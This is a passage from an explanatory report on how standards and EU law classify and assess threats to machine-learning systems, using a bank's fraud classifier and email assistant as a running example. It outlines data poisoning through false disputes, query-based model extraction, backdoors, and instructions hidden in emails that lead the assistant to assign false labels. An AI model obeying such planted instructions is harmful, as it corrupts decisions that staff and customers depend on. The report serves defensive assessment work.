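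| Training data provider | The data company, and customers who dispute payments |
| Consumer | Merchants who request scores, and staff who use the assistant |
| Outsider | Anyone who can influence an input, such as by emailing the disputes department |

One person can have several roles, and ETSI mentions a consumer who also provides training data. For example, a merchant might sell payment records to the data company and also request scores from the bank. A conventional access review would probably list him only as a user of the scoring interface.

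Some attackers may want to make people distrust the system. ETSI calls this "reputational compromise" and treats it as a loss of availability. Its example is an attacker who floods a security analyst with false alarms until she stops trusting the software. At the bank, managers could switch the classifier off after it wrongly held many payments, which would help every fraudster.

The ontology covers attacks that use AI as well as attacks on machine learning, so an assessor has to separate the two. ETSI cites a case in which criminals used software to imitate a voice and persuaded an employee of an energy company to transfer $240,000. Criminals could similarly use a language model to write hundreds of convincing disputes, but the disputes would harm the classifier in the same way if people had written them.

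### NIST's classification by attack and attacker

NIST's taxonomy and the 2020 interview study with 28 organisations are separate works that share the title *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the life-cycle stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies these categories to the false disputes and the 31-query extraction attack.

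| What NIST considers | False disputes | Extraction with 31 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Type of machine learning | Supervised | Supervised |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training | Deployment |
| Goal | Make the classifier hold a competitor's payments | Copy the classifier |
| Capability | Add labelled examples | Send chosen payments and receive exact probabilities |
| Knowledge | Disputes become labels | The model's features and the formula it uses |

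The row on capability is the most useful for choosing a defence. If the bank stops returning exact probabilities, the merchant loses a capability that the 31-query attack needs, and an analyst can then look for extraction attacks that don't need them. The bank can't take away customers' ability to file false disputes, because they must be able to report fraud. It can only limit how much each group of customers contributes to the training data.

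For predictive AI, which produces a score or category, NIST defines three main classes of attack: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, which produces text or other content, it adds misuse. The bank therefore needs to use the predictive classes for its classifier and the generative ones for its assistant.

An attack that crosses from one system to the other, such as a hidden instruction that produces a false label, belongs on both lists. If different teams assess the assistant and the classifier, each may assume the other has dealt with the attack.

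An analyst who starts from attackers' goals would also overlook people who corrupt the training data unintentionally. Suppose a customer who has never heard of the classifier disputes a genuine payment just to get her money back. Her false label has the same effect on training as one from the shopkeeper's accomplices. Ordinary refund fraud like hers may well produce more false labels than any organised campaign.

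NIST built the taxonomy from a survey of research papers and concentrated on the attacks that researchers have studied most and found effective. The categories have a firm basis because someone has demonstrated most of the attacks in them. But this approach may favour attacks that a researcher can try on a public dataset over those that depend on recruiting accomplices.

### From the 2019 draft to the draft of November 2026

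NIST has revised the taxonomy repeatedly as attacks and systems have changed.

| Date | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Draft report | A first taxonomy, concerned with training and with use of the finished model |
| March 2023 | Draft of AI 100-2 | Replaced the 2019 draft |
| January 2024 | AI 100-2, 2023 edition | The first final version, as voluntary guidelines |
| March 2025 | AI 100-2, 2025 edition | A reorganised section on generative AI, and an index of attacks and mitigations |
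| November 2026 | Draft SP 2400-102 | A focus on agents, with a separate index of attacks on them |

The index is the main practical improvement of the 2025 edition. Vassilev, the NIST researcher who leads the work, presented it as a precise way to refer to individual attacks, and expected companies to use it in compliance-checking products. A purchasing department could ask a supplier which attacks in the index it has tested for, instead of whether it protects its models against "AI threats". That edition also gave more attention to agents and to attacks through suppliers.

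But an entry in the index doesn't mean that a good defence exists. Vassilev said in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques", so NIST discusses the limits of some defences along with the defences. A product that checks whether a supplier has responded to every entry would show that the supplier knows about the attacks, but not that its responses work.

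NIST released the latest draft on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The main change is that the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, according to NIST (2026). It adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. NIST still sorts attacks by type of machine learning, stage and attacker, so an organisation that used the 2025 edition can keep its basic approach.

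The bank would also need the agent index if it let its assistant take actions such as issuing refunds. A separate index makes attacks on agents easier to find, but an organisation that consults only one index could miss threats.

The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term. SI would include the bank's logistic fraud model, so the draft isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

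This is awkward for a document meant to establish a common language. In ETSI's 2025 definitions, "artificial super intelligence" means intelligence significantly beyond that of humans across a comprehensive range of fields. A European supplier that reads "SI" this way could reasonably answer that it doesn't sell any. Until the terms settle, a bank that borrows questions from the draft should write "AI" or "machine learning" instead of "SI".

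### Threat descriptions in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it in October 2026. It belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27001 but gives guidance on threats to AI instead of a list of controls to audit. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the company IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. Each threat gets about a page, which describes the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it.

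This is easier for non-specialists to use than NIST's hierarchy because an assessor can read one page and turn it into questions. Under poisoning, for instance, the bank could ask what would happen if customers filed false disputes, how staff would notice them, and what they would do next.

One clause covers how mitigations interact with threats and with each other, which is useful because a defence against one threat can make another worse. If the bank keeps years of old training data to undo poisoning, a thief who gets into the archive can steal more customer records, but a plain checklist would list the archive as an improvement.

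The annexes provide other ways into the list:

- **Annex A** matches attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets. Someone responsible for the training data can start there and find the attacks that concern it.
- **Annex B** covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. It should suit security staff who know the conventional version, such as flooding a server with traffic, but may not know that a few unusually demanding inputs can also overload a model.
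- **Annex C** covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. If ten banks did this, each would have to accept changes to the model that came from payments it couldn't inspect.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. It says the standard largely disregards insider threats and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power failures.

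Established security practices can easily fill part of this gap. ISO says they remain essential, and a bank that follows ISO/IEC 27001 will already have controls for power failures and dishonest employees. The page on poisoning is still useful, since an employee who relabels fraud as legitimate is poisoning the data, but an assessor who reads it may not think to suspect an employee.

Accidental labelling errors are a more serious omission because the older standards don't cover them either. The 100 false labels that raised the limit in the simple threshold model would have had the same effect if a software fault had caused them. The bank can use some of the same defences, since rechecking a sample of labels will find accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. But an assessor who excludes every threat that has no attacker won't think of doing so.

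The commentary also notes that the standard addresses threats to the owner of an AI system, but not threats to users or third parties. This matters when the owner isn't the main victim. In the shopkeeper's campaign, the bank might lose only some fees and a little goodwill, while the competitor could lose his busiest week of sales. An assessor who considers only the bank's losses might decide that the attack isn't worth preventing.

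A further criticism is that the standard's emphasis on detection might wrongly suggest that passive controls, such as withholding exact probabilities, can't work against an attack nobody has noticed. Active responses, such as suspending an account, do depend on detection.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange

Formal standards take years to agree, so their drafters also use public catalogues that specialists can update more quickly. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at one step) from techniques (ways of achieving it). An analyst can therefore describe an attack as a sequence of steps, including the composite attacks that ETSI's tree can't show.

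The security community OWASP runs the AI Exchange, a free collaborative document about threats to AI and controls against them. It refers to ATLAS for several attacks, including evasion and denial of service. OWASP offers the Exchange as material for standards, including ISO/IEC 27090, and doesn't intend it to be a standard itself. Rob van der Veer, who started the Exchange, was also the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, the AI life cycle standard that ISO/IEC 27090 uses. Agreement between the Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090 is therefore not independent confirmation that they are right.

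In an early version, OWASP sorted threats by where and how the attack happens, not by the damage. Model theft therefore appears three times:

- reading the parameters from a live system after breaking into the network
- stealing them from the developers' environment
- reproducing the model by using it and collecting its answers

The three entries describe threats that cause similar harm but need different defences. If model theft had a single entry, a supplier might answer for all three threats by saying only that it encrypts its disks.

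OWASP's version also includes rules for deciding which threats to skip, and some of them are risky. OWASP tells readers with a generative model to ignore evasion and model inversion, and rates the risk of membership inference for such models as "low to zero". But NIST includes both evasion and privacy attacks for generative AI. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since OWASP separately warns that generative models may reveal sensitive training data. Still, given what Hayes and colleagues found about repeated training data, a bank that fine-tunes its assistant shouldn't skip the membership inference test.

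### Two attacks in all three classifications

The table adds an honest mistake to the two attacks, to show how each scheme deals with bad data when nobody means any harm.

| Case | ETSI | NIST | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The shopkeeper's false disputes** | Information corruption in the tree, and "learn" among the attacker's aims | Poisoning of a predictive system | Poisoning |
| **A merchant's extraction with 31 queries** | No clear branch in the tree, but "reveal" among the aims | Privacy attack | Model stealing |
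| **A customer who forgets a purchase and disputes it** | Could count as information corruption | No place, because there is no attacker | Largely left out |

The schemes are most alike in how they cover the false disputes. Each has a category for poisoning, which would give an assessor a reason to ask where the labels come from. But the categories are broad, and none of their names mentions customers with valid accounts, so the bank still has to add a question about them.

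They differ more on extraction. It fits only the privacy class among NIST's three for predictive AI, but that name could mislead a bank that gives all privacy questions to its data-protection officer. The officer might rate the risk as low because the 31 numbers in the fraud model contain almost no information about any single customer, while the head of fraud prevention, who would worry about evasion, never sees the question. The term "model stealing" is clearer about what the attacker takes, but it covers stealing the model file as well as copying the model through queries.

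A backdoor attack fits two categories, poisoning and evasion, because the attacker first poisons the training data and later sends the trigger to the model. ETSI notes that a backdoor lets its owner carry out evasion reliably, and OWASP has a separate entry for evasion after data poisoning. ISO27001security summarises evasion in ISO/IEC 27090 as involving specially made prompts and training inputs, although others would call the use of such training inputs poisoning. An organisation that counts threats in each category could therefore count a backdoor once, twice or not at all.

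The honest mistake shows the biggest gap. ETSI's tree can accommodate such a mistake because ETSI defines a threat as a potential cause of an incident, which doesn't require bad intentions. The Berryville list and STRIDE-AI's failure table both explicitly include honest mistakes, so the bank could use either alongside the official schemes.

The bank can also measure how much the categories confuse its own staff. ETSI mentions Cohen's kappa, a statistic that shows how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce, as a way to compare AI models. It works equally well for two analysts who sort the same threats:

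κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two analysts sort 50 descriptions of attacks into "poisoning" and "evasion", and agree on 40. If each analyst puts half the descriptions in each category, they would agree on about 25 by chance. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If most of the ten disagreements were about backdoors, the bank could give backdoors their own line on the form.

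## What do standards and EU law require, and who checks it?

Even if the bank's analysts agree on a name for every threat, the classification doesn't oblige them to test for any. Obligations come from laws and from standards that an organisation has chosen or promised to follow. One such standard is ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

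### Thirteen principles over five phases

ETSI sets out 13 principles, each with several numbered provisions, and names the groups mainly responsible for most of them. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators put it into use and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
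| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
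| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | No group named, but mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
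| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

One organisation can have several roles. The bank built and runs its fraud classifier, so it is both developer and operator. For the assistant, the publisher of the language model is a developer and the bank is the operator. If the bank fine-tunes the model, it becomes a developer too, because it has adapted the model.

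ETSI also defines end-users, such as the merchants who request fraud scores, and "affected entities", whom developers and operators should help after a security incident. The second definition seems to contain a mistake, because it covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Read literally, it excludes people who are directly affected, such as a customer whose payment the classifier wrongly holds, although ETSI probably meant to include them.

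### What "shall" and "should" mean for an assessor

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation can ignore a recommendation and still claim to conform to the standard, but it can't ignore a requirement. Of the 72 numbered provisions in EN 304 223, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both.

Provision 5.1.3-1, one of the four, requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. It recommends, but does not require, that threat modelling address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

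Suppose an assessor visits two banks. The first includes attacks on machine learning in its threat analysis, while the second covers only conventional threats. Both meet the requirement, so the assessor can criticise the second bank for leaving out data poisoning but can't fail it under this provision. A customer told only that both banks conform won't learn about the difference.

The second bank might still fail under other provisions. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines to include data poisoning. A bank that has never considered poisoning would find it hard to show that its classifier withstands it. Provision 5.1.2-1 also requires a documented assessment of AI security risks when an organisation decides whether to create a system. These two provisions therefore give an assessor a stronger basis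 for asking the bank to address poisoning than the provision on threat analysis does.

This argument is weaker for membership inference and model inversion. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended results, and that definition doesn't cover someone who learns about the training data from a model's normal answers.

There is a reasonable case for a recommendation rather than a requirement. A model that predicts the weather from public measurements has no personal records to reveal, so a compulsory analysis of membership inference would waste time. But ETSI could have required analysts to consider each named attack and explain any they left out. ISO/IEC 27001 similarly requires organisations to justify each Annex A control they exclude. The bank can ask in its own supplier questionnaire, "Which of these attacks did you leave out of your threat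 analysis, and why?"

### Components from other companies

The rule for external components is stricter. Under provision 5.1.2-4, a developer or operator that uses one "shall" carry out a risk assessment and due diligence that cover AI-specific risks. The bank therefore has to consider these risks when it downloads a language model, whereas the provision on analysing its own system only recommends doing so. ETSI doesn't list the risks that the component assessment has to cover, so a short one might leave out backdoors.

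Three other requirements make the assessment more useful:

- Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that others can check that they have the right files.
- Operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections.
- Developers and operators have to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use.

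Under the last requirement, if the publisher of the assistant's language model claims that the model resists 95% of hidden instructions in emails, the bank has to run the evaluation itself. The bank might get 80% because its customers' emails are longer or in another language. But repeating the publisher's evaluations is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

ETSI also recognises that a developer may know about a threat but be unable to remove it. The developer then has to tell the operator, who has to tell the end-users. In the bank's case, the publisher would have to warn the bank that the model may follow instructions hidden in emails, and the bank would have to warn the staff who accept the assistant's labels.

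### Limits on access to a model

Under Provision 5.2.2-2, developers that let outside customers or partners use a model through an online interface "shall apply controls" that mitigate attacks through that interface. ETSI's example is a limit on how often someone can use the model, which makes it harder to reverse engineer the model or poison it quickly.

The bank could set a limit of 1,000 queries a day and tell an assessor that it meets the provision. The limit would follow ETSI's example but would not stop the 31-query extraction. A careful assessor would ask someone to try copying the classifier within the limit, then compare the copy's answers with the original's.

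ETSI's provision 5.2.5-4 recommends that developers evaluate a model's outputs to make sure users can't reverse engineer its non-public aspects or its training data. This evaluation would expose the problem, but because it is only recommended, the bank can skip it and still conform.

### Records of public training data

ETSI's provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where they got public training data, how they obtained it and how they use it in the model, because "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

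Suppose a security company reports that an attacker bought an expired domain on 3 March and replaced its pages, which the host removed on 20 March. If a developer's records show a download from that domain on 10 March, the data may be poisoned, but this attack can't have affected data downloaded on 12 February. A developer who recorded only the address wouldn't know which case applied, and one who recorded nothing wouldn't know whether the training data included the domain.

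The requirement covers public data, not the bank's disputes or the payment records it buys. For those, ETSI only recommends documenting the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback.

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is more useful for the disputes. It requires checks and "sanitisation" of data, which organisations have to repeat when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The bank revises its model this way every week, when it retrains the classifier on disputed payments. ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content, so checking for missing fields and negative amounts wouldn't be enough. An assessor can therefore ask how the bank looks for false disputes, though ETSI doesn't specify how many it has to find.

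### Which provisions require a test result?

Some provisions require a document, others an activity, and a few a test. The table lists the evidence an assessor would need beyond a "yes" answer.

| Provision | Force | Could a bare "yes" hide a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats (5.1.3-1) | Shall, but should for AI-specific attacks | Yes, the analysis may omit poisoning |
| Assess external components (5.1.2-4) | Shall | Yes, unless the assessor reads the assessment |
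| Mitigate attacks through the interface (5.2.2-2) | Shall | Yes, a limit may exist and not stop the attack |
| Document public training data (5.2.4-2) | Shall | Less easily, because the assessor can inspect the records |
| Repeat evaluations of released models (5.2.3-3) | Shall | Less easily, because there must be results, but the tests may be unsuitable |
| Test before release (5.2.5-1) | Shall | Yes, the test may have gone badly |
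| Check outputs for reverse engineering (5.2.5-4) | Should | The bank can answer "no" and still conform |

ETSI sets no pass mark for any of these tests. A developer could test its model, find that outsiders can copy it, and release it anyway. It would have met the requirement to test, although it might fail the requirement to mitigate attacks through the interface.

Recommendations are especially common in Principles 9 and 12, on testing and monitoring, where only three of the ten provisions are requirements. Developers have to test before release, and operators have to test before deployment and log what the system and its users do. Using independent testers and analysing the logs for signs of data poisoning are only recommended, so the bank could log every merchant's queries, never look at them, and still conform.

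### How does TS 104 216 fit in?

ETSI intends a companion document, TS 104 216, to help with these judgements. It describes the document as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223, and the title refers to "conformance assessment". To be useful to the bank's assessor, the guidance would have to explain what evidence is sufficient for each provision. For the provision on access to a model, for example, it could require the current query limit or, as much better evidence, the results of an attempted extraction.

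In January 2026, the British technology trade association techUK listed TS 104 216 as still in development in its article *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Even a finished version would be optional, because EN 304 223 lists it among references that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". Two assessors could therefore use different methods, and one could accept a document where the other insisted on a test.

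Nobody has to check conformity with EN 304 223 unless a contract or another rule demands it. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps organisations use AI standards, expects companies to refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements, and to use it when gathering evidence for audits. The customer, or an auditor paid by the supplier, would often do the checking.

Following the standard also doesn't show that a company complies with EU law. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. The legal requirements come from the EU AI Act, which has its own planned standards.

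### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main security duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, and AI in products such as machinery that fall under the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III covers systems that assess whether people are creditworthy but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud classifier would normally fall outside these duties. But if the bank also built a model to decide which customers can have a loan, that model would be high-risk.

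The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem.

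| Named in Article 15(5) | Possible example for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A broker supplies false repayment records for training |
| Model poisoning | The bank builds on a downloaded model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant adjusts the details of an application until the model accepts it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone works out from the scores whether a person's loan was in the training data |
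| Model flaws | A fraudster finds an unusual combination of answers that always gets a good score |

The words "unauthorised third parties" raise the same difficulty as the definition of integrity in STRIDE-AI. A broker with a contract is authorised to send records to the bank, so on a narrow reading he isn't covered. A more sensible reading is that he has permission to send records but not to manipulate the model with false ones. The mention of data poisoning supports this reading, because poisoning often comes through people who are allowed to supply data.

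The duty applies to the whole AI system, not just the model inside it, according to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This helps when no good defence exists for the model itself. For instance, the bank could have staff check the documents behind every large loan, so that a manipulated score would be less likely to lead to a payment.

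A simple "yes" on a questionnaire shouldn't satisfy Article 15(5), which requires the system to be resilient. But the paragraph sets no test or threshold. Elsewhere, the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. The provider therefore needs some test results, but it still has to decide which attacks to try and how to express the level.

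*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how easily such a duty can turn back into a checklist. One of its yes-or-no items is whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A bank could answer "yes" even if the report showed that an applicant can fool the model on the third attempt. The bank's own form should also include space for what the test found and what the bank changed afterwards.

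### Later deadlines and one finished standard

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The first date applies to the bank's loan model and is 16 months later than originally planned.

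Late standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed their April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing that the Parliament has since updated.

Some of these standards can become "harmonised". If the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the legal requirements it covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it meets the law.

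By October 2026, the Commission had published a reference to one such standard, EN 18286. It deals with quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to organise its work. The presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The bank could therefore use EN 18286 to show that it has procedures for designing and testing the loan model, but not that the model resists data poisoning under Article 15.

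### What the draft cybersecurity standard would test

The planned standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026, and Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July, according to the catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. After publication, the standard will create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also adds its reference to the Official Journal.

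The draft is much closer to a test plan than ETSI's standard is. CEN-CENELEC first ask providers to identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each of the main attacks named in the Act, the draft then has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. A further chapter covers testing, with clauses on:

- resistance to poisoning
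- adversarial attacks, including assumptions about what the attacker knows
- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of the model or algorithm
- combined attacks carried out by a team of testers
- criteria for accepting the results

How much the attacker is assumed to know can change a test's result considerably. If a provider reports that 5% of attacks succeeded, the bank needs to know whether the testers had the model's weights or saw only its decisions, "accepted" or "rejected".

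CEN and CENELEC intend the draft to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. If the final clauses include specific criteria, an assessor could reject a supplier that had tested its model and got a poor result. But providers that can't reasonably implement a particular technique may use another measure if they justify it in their technical documentation. This is sensible, because some defences don't exist for some models. It also means an assessor may judge the quality of a written explanation instead of a test result.

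The draft's definitions fill some gaps in the Act. The draft counts membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as confidentiality attacks, and it defines indirect prompt injection, which Article 15(5) doesn't name. Like ETSI's TVRA, it defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so false labels violate integrity. It covers honest mistakes less clearly, because it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as protection against malicious third parties. The Act's separate data governance rules are better suited to honest mistakes.

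The bank couldn't use the draft as its only security standard even after publication, because CEN and CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Providers can also apply the draft to systems that aren't high-risk, so the bank could use the poisoning tests on its fraud classifier, although the law doesn't require this.

Under an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final formal vote if their national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then deal with members' comments in the next version. If they use this route for prEN 18282, the first edition that providers rely on could still contain a flaw that a member had already pointed out, such as a weak poisoning test.

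### A second route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including most software sold in the EU. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the law treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

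This saves a manufacturer from proving the same thing twice, but an assessor should check what the declaration covers. If it includes secure updates and access control but not data poisoning, it doesn't show that the product meets Article 15's requirements on poisoning.

The standards for this route are also at an early stage. The first one came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

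### Who checks a high-risk system?

For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The bank would therefore assess its own loan model, compile the technical documentation and declare that the model complies, without first needing approval from an outside body.

Public authorities can check the bank's assessment afterwards. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that in Germany the financial regulator BaFin will supervise the market for AI used in regulated financial services, while the Federal Network Agency coordinates enforcement generally. If BaFin asked how the loan model resists data poisoning, the bank would have to explain its measures and produce evidence. Until a regulator asks, the quality of the assessment depends largely on the bank's own staff.

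Products such as medical devices may need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. But putting a high-risk AI system into a product doesn't automatically make this assessment compulsory. Under the Digital Omnibus, the manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it.

Notified bodies approved under the product laws can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin. A manufacturer planning an assessment after the permission ends should check that the body also has approval under the AI Act.

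### NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 for companies in general, but many organisations already use NIST's SP 800-53 controls. NIST has been adapting these controls to AI through overlays. An overlay selects controls from the main catalogue and adjusts or explains them for a particular kind of system, so an organisation can keep its existing list.

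In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. The bank would need the generative AI overlay for its assistant and the predictive AI overlay for its fraud classifier. At the start of 2026, NIST was still developing the overlays.

Control CM-3, on configuration changes, is an old control that can apply to machine learning. It requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, then review the security effects of each proposed change before approving it. The bank currently applies this to code. Under an AI-specific reading, retraining the classifier on new data would also count as a controlled change. Before using the new version, staff would have to compare its decisions with the previous version's, check whether any group of customers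 supplied an unusual number of disputes, and keep the old version available.

A bank could answer "yes" to a question about change control even if a manager had approved 52 retrainings without looking at the data. But NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, lets assessors examine documents, interview staff and test how a control works. An assessor could put simulated false disputes into a copy of the training data and see whether the review caught them.

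NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile helps an organisation decide which outcomes to work on first. It isn't a pass-or-fail test, so if a supplier said it "follows the Cyber AI Profile", the bank would still know little about whether anyone had tried to poison or copy the supplier's model.

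## Are separate machine-learning questions needed, and do they work?

Separate questions about machine learning are worth asking only if organisations would otherwise miss the threats. Three studies of people who build or protect machine-learning systems, published between 2020 and 2023, suggest that many organisations were missing them at the time.

### What practitioners knew

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 Microsoft study, is based on interviews at 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity and two banks. At each one, researchers interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations considered the security of AI important to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security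 analyst worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

The figure of 25 out of 28 organisations without the right tools comes from the study's introduction. In the findings it is 22 out of 25, because three government organisations didn't answer satisfactorily, but the share is just under 90% either way. The sample included no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so companies in other fields may have been even less prepared.

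The interviewers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used an anonymous online survey to reach more people. It had 139 participants from at least 26 countries. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. The 28.7% may be too high for the profession as a whole, because the researchers recruited partly from an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks.

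Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges. Participants mentioned ordinary security problems, such as controlling user access, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, investigated why machine-learning systems lack defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They didn't mention security when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half the participants had never heard of attacks on machine learning, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a running model for such attacks. The researchers recruited participants through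 Upwork, a website for freelancers, and caution that the results may not apply to the whole profession.

Newer work still relies on these studies, which are now several years old. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) calls practitioners' awareness "generally quite low", but bases this on earlier research, including interviews in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of four common attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) modeled new interviews on Microsoft's. One of its hypotheses was that companies' policies already follow good practice on these threats, so researchers still thought this worth testing in 2026.

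Neither Microsoft's list of attacks nor the one used by Grosse and colleagues included indirect prompt injection, so the older figures can't show how many organisations would recognise the threat to the bank's assistant.

### The case for extending the old standards

Low awareness doesn't prove that organisations need a separate questionnaire, because guidance on applying the existing one to machine learning might be enough. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) make this argument in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They write that AI "is in its essence software", so measures for software can also protect AI if people get adequate guidance.

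Their main example is data poisoning. Poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which existing software quality standards cover, so guidance could simply tell readers to apply those standards. They include ISO 9001, on quality management, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. At the bank, a quality manager might recheck a sample of dispute labels every week, much as a factory inspects a sample of parts.

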